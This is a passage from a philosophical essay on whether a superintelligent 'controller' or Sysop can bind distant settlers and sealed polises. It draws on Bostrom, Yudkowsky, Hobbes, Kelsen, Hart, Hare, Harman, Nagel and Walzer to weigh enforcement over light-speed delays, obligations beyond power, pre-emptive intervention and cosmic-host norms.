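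A controller could also extend its direct control by sending a copy of itself with the settlers, because the copy could stop an act as it happened. Altering the settlers before they left would have much the same effect. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, imagines parents who want their child to take over the family farm and could legally inject a serum that would guarantee that choice. They might decide not to, out of respect for the child's autonomy, and just hope the child chooses the farm. A controller that gave settlers such a serum would not need to follow them, because it would already have made their decisions.

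Other methods leave the settlers able to refuse. The controller could let them go only if they promised to obey its rules and left some property behind as a guarantee. Holding them until they promise is direct control, but they can break the promise once they are out of range. Suppose the property is worth 100 units to them. If they break a rule at the nearest star, it will be about 8.5 years before they hear that they have lost the property. If they discount the future at 5% a year, that loss counts for only about 66 units when they decide whether to break the rule, so they would break it for a gain of 70.

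Trade and threats work in a similar way. Bostrom points out that an agent can influence people in a place it doesn't control by making things they care about elsewhere depend on what they do. The controller could sell new medicines only to settlements that ban slavery, or threaten to destroy settlements that allow it. But it would need to know what was happening inside them. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that civilisations may only be able to check what happens at the boundary where they meet. A settlement could then appear to comply by freeing the slaves at its port while keeping others inland.

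People don't need inspectors to make them follow norms they have made their own. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom (2022) suggests that people may first follow a norm to avoid others' anger and later come to value it for its own sake, a process he calls "intrinsification". A settler who values keeping her promises in this way will keep them however far away she lives. An upbringing that lets her question the norm also leaves her free to give it up, which the serum does not.

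### An answer that takes eight and a half years

The nearest star to the Sun is about 4.25 light years away, and no signal can travel faster than light. A settlement there that asked the controller a question would wait 8.5 years for the answer, so it could complete only 11 such exchanges in a century. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would experience each wait as 8.5 million years.

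Many questions can't wait that long. Suppose a settler is about to delete a program, her neighbour says it is a citizen, and the rules don't mention programs of that kind. A local agent has to interpret the rules, whether a copy of the controller, a court or a meeting of the settlers.

Medieval towns had a milder version of this problem. Many in central and eastern Europe adopted the law of Magdeburg, a German city, and asked the city's jurors to advise on hard cases, although Magdeburg had no power over most of these towns. In 1356, King Casimir III of Poland set up a court in Kraków so that his subjects would stop appealing to a foreign city. The Polish towns kept their Magdeburg law, but a Polish court now had the final authority to interpret it.

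Interpretations can drift even if everyone is honest. Suppose the rules protect every mind above a certain level of complexity, and the local agent's rulings raise that level by 1% a year. The controller sends corrections, but each one reaches the nearest star 8.5 years after the rulings it corrects, so the level there would stay about 9% too high (1.01^8.5 ≈ 1.09). For a settlement 100 light years away, the delay would be 200 years and the level would be about seven times what it should be. If the local agent stopped accepting corrections, the level could keep rising without limit.

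Calling the level "too high" assumes that the controller's own interpretation has stayed the same. If it has drifted too, the settlers could fairly claim that they, not the controller, have kept to the original rules. A local copy of the controller would have a strong case for this claim, because it started with the same rules and the same ability to interpret them.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* suggests that such delays favour either governments that cover only a few stars or simple large-scale arrangements that stay stable for a very long time. Simple rules are easier to preserve, but they leave more for the local agent to decide. For example, settlers could preserve a ban on torture unchanged for a million years and still disagree about which programs can feel pain.

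### Private universes

A settlement at another star can still receive messages, but in March 2001 Jim Fehlinger asked about people who would be completely out of touch. He was thinking of Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which people move into a simulated universe that no longer depends on the outside world. He asked whether someone could gain direct control of their own computronium by splitting off a universe and leaving the Sysop behind for good, and whether they could take a friend.

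Yudkowsky quoted these questions, but in his reply he allowed exit only from a disaster in which staying would mean extinction. He did not say whether someone could leave in ordinary times just because they wanted to.

Nobody knows how to split off a universe, but the expansion of space could have a similar effect. Because that expansion is accelerating, settlers in a distant enough galaxy would eventually be beyond the reach of any new signal from the Solar System.

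Mill's harm principle seems to allow a man to move beyond the controller's reach by himself, because he harms nobody by going. But he could create new people once he got there, and nobody outside could help them. If he takes a friend, the friend may regret it when it is too late to come back. The controller can act only before they leave, so to prevent any later crime it would have to restrict people who have done nothing wrong.

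The worst case is a polis whose rulers torture "countless trillions" of victims behind unbreakable defences. Yudkowsky considered this a worse danger than war between polises. Nobody could enforce a rule against torture there, and the rulers would ignore it. The rule still applies to them only if people can have obligations that nobody can enforce.

### Whether obligations outlast power

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that subjects' obligation to obey a sovereign lasts "as long, and no longer" than its power to protect them, because people can't give up the right to protect themselves when nobody else can do it. On this view, settlers whom the controller could not protect would owe it no obedience, even if it could punish them by bombarding their settlement.

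Hobbes thought the laws of nature, such as the law to seek peace, always bind people to want peace, but bind them to act on that desire only when they can do so safely. The rulers of the polis are perfectly safe, so they can't use fear as an excuse. However, Hobbes based these laws on self-preservation, and it is hard to see why self-preservation would require the rulers to spare victims who can never threaten them.

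Kelsen also tied obligation to power, but less closely. On his account, a law can remain valid when people break it, but only if it belongs to a legal order that is effective on the whole. Austrian law, for example, stopped being valid when Germany annexed Austria in 1938. He called effectiveness a condition of validity, but not the reason for it. Like Hart, he denied that a robber's threats create a duty to obey. His reason was that no valid norm authorises the robber to give orders.

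It is unclear how this condition applies to a distant settlement. If six billion people in the Solar System obey the controller and 10,000 settlers don't, the controller's legal order is effective on the whole but not in the settlement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* explains that a legally valid norm must belong to a system that is in force in a given place and time. The settlers could argue that their star is a separate place, and the controller could reply that it is a disobedient province.

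H. L. A. Hart agreed that a legal rule can be valid even if people disobey it, but he thought it was usually pointless to judge people's rights by a system that nearly everyone disregards. In *The Concept of Law*, he gave the example of a Russian émigré who still claims property under tsarist law. The controller would be in a similar position if it kept issuing building permits to a settlement that had ignored it for three centuries.

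Kelsen and Hart were writing about law, and a ban on torture may not depend on anyone having made it law. Kelsen argued that a norm's validity always comes from another norm, never from a fact. A child ought to go to school because her father ordered it only if children ought to obey their fathers. The fact that the controller built the settlers' ship gives them no duty to obey unless people ought to obey whoever equips them. Kelsen also described systems in which people accept norms for their content, as when someone derives "You must not hurt your neighbor" from "You shall love your neighbor". A ban on torture that was valid for its content would not need the controller to issue or enforce it.

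R. M. Hare argued in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that moral judgements are universal. If you judge an act wrong, you must also judge wrong any other act with the same general features, and the names of people and places are not general features. Someone who thinks it wrong to torture a mind on Earth must therefore think it equally wrong to torture a similar mind in a sealed polis.

This determines what the controller has to say to be consistent, but it gives the rulers less reason to listen. Hare thought most people would change their minds if they fully imagined being in their victims' position. He admitted that this might not change the mind of a fanatic who sincerely accepted that others should torture him if he were in that position.

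In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman argued that when we say it was wrong *of someone* to do something, we assume that they share an implicit agreement with us that gives them a reason not to do it. If intelligent beings from outer space had no concern for human life, he thought, it would be odd to say that it was wrong of them to hurt us, although we could still call them enemies and fight them.

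On Harman's view, the controller might have to stop saying that the rulers of the polis *ought* not to torture anyone. But it could still call their society evil and, if it got the chance, rescue the victims. His view therefore affects whether the controller can blame the rulers more than whether it can act against them.

Settlers could also move outside a shared agreement gradually, as their norms changed. Bostrom imagines two communities, one holding that everybody ought to favour only group B and the other that everybody ought to favour only group G. If they live far apart, members of B could say that the other community has a different concept, "ought*", which need not concern them. If they have to deal with each other, Bostrom recommends that they work out shared norms, at least for those dealings. A controller could do the same with a distant settlement, though it would have to give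 up some of its own rules.

Whether an obligation crosses borders may also depend on what it requires. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel argued that basic human rights and a duty to relieve desperate need apply everywhere, but that people owe each other economic justice, such as limits on inequality, only if they live under the same sovereign. He reasoned that a state forces its citizens to obey rules it makes in their name, so it has to justify the inequalities those rules create. Nagel didn't think existing international bodies had this relationship with individuals.

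Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel replied in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006) that there are possibilities between humanitarian aid and full equality. International organisations such as the World Trade Organization make rules that countries can't realistically avoid. Cohen and Sabel argued that such organisations, though not states, may have to take account of the interests of everyone their rules affect.

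On either view, a ban on torture would still cover the settlers. Their claim to an equal share of the Solar System is less secure, and on Nagel's view they might lose it once they governed themselves. On Cohen and Sabel's view, the controller would still owe them a hearing if they depended on its medicines and it set the terms of trade. On Nagel's view, the controller could also escape some of its duties by expelling people, which is a good reason to ask whether the settlers were expelled.

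### Acting before it is too late

A ban on torture could still cover the rulers of the polis without permitting the controller to attack them. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that countries should normally not intervene in other countries, because he thinks people should normally win their freedom by their own efforts. He makes an exception for intervening to stop acts that "shock the moral conscience of mankind", such as massacre or enslavement. One of his examples is India's 1971 invasion of East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which stopped the Pakistani army from killing civilians there.

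A polis that tortured trillions of people would clearly qualify. Its victims could hardly free themselves, since the rulers would have created them to be powerless. The controller could therefore justify intervening at any time, but it would be able to intervene only before the defences were complete.

The harder case is a polis that has built most of its defences and not yet hurt anyone. Walzer allows a state to strike first if an enemy manifestly intends to injure it, active preparation makes that intent dangerous, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. He meant these conditions for self-defence, but they are also useful for protecting others. Unbreakable defences would meet the third condition, because nobody could intervene once they were finished. But a community may want them only for privacy or because it fears attack, and neither motive shows an intent to torture.

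Suppose 1,000 communities want unbreakable defences, and one would use them to torture people. If the controller waits for evidence of intent, it may miss that community. If it bans such defences, it burdens 999 innocent communities, but they can keep ordinary walls and most of their privacy. With trillions of possible victims, the ban seems justified, and it is much milder than an invasion. The Sysop's quiet presence on Earth would serve the same purpose.

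But the same reasoning could stop anyone from ever leaving. If a traveller has a one in a billion chance of creating a trillion victims, the expected number of victims is still 1,000. A controller that considered only this number would keep everyone at home. Under Walzer's requirement of intent and preparation, the controller would need evidence about each traveller, which would protect innocent travellers but also let some torturers through.

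As a compromise, the controller could let Corwin leave in a starship made of SysopMatter that did whatever he asked except hurt someone without their consent. This would restrict an innocent traveller much less than keeping him at home, and it would protect anyone he created. Gordon Worley would still object to the ship's veto, and the ship would need to be able to recognise a victim. The compromise wouldn't work for a private universe if the traveller could leave all SysopMatter behind. The controller would then have to choose between trusting him and refusing to let him go.

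### Norms from outside

If the controller's rules can cover people it doesn't control, then other powers' rules might cover the controller. Bostrom uses the term *cosmic host* for the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, a god, or anyone running our world as a simulation. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, partly because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

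Bostrom compares people to a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. The worker should consider what the senior manager wants, even if only the junior manager can affect her directly. A controller might likewise turn out to be subordinate to the host. It would then have a prudential reason to follow the host's norms, since the host might reward or punish it, perhaps by changing things elsewhere that it cared about.

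Bostrom also argues that there could be moral reasons to follow these norms. If the other passengers in a sleeping compartment want the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. The host might also know more about morality than we do, or its norms might be part of what makes moral claims true. He therefore thinks people should design a superintelligence to be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates and does not insist on its own idea of fairness.

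If a controller applies its ban on torture to a polis it cannot reach, it cannot consistently dismiss the host's norms merely because the host cannot enforce them. It might still reject them for what they require. Bostrom mentions, for example, that the host could give civilisations influence in proportion to their energy, at "one joule of free energy one vote". A controller might comply with that norm out of prudence and still think it unjust to civilisations with little energy.

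*What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that a rule is domination rather than a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it at almost no loss to itself. Bostrom recognises a related danger in his own account of morality, which bases moral truth on norms that powerful actors have done the most to shape. He replies that norms protecting the weak may still develop, for example when an elite group needs wider support against its rivals. He also suggests that our word "wrong" may refer to a fixed standard, so a society would not make "might makes right" true by adopting it.

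The LessWrong post also lists five assumptions behind Bostrom's argument. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some useful sense, at least some must be able to coordinate, and they must have stable preferences about the cosmos. Some of those preferences must give us reasons to act, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%. The post describes civilisations that might not fit the assumptions, such as ones that hide from others or lie dormant until the universe cools.

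A 3% chance could still justify precautions that take little effort. Bostrom guesses that the host would want newcomers to be modest, to cooperate and to avoid harming anything the host was likely to care about. A benevolent controller would probably do most of this anyway. These guesses help less with the torturing polis. The host might want the controller to stop the torture, or it might want outsiders not to interfere, much as some theologians think God permits evil so that people can have free will. Unless it heard from the host, the controller would have to decide by its own values.
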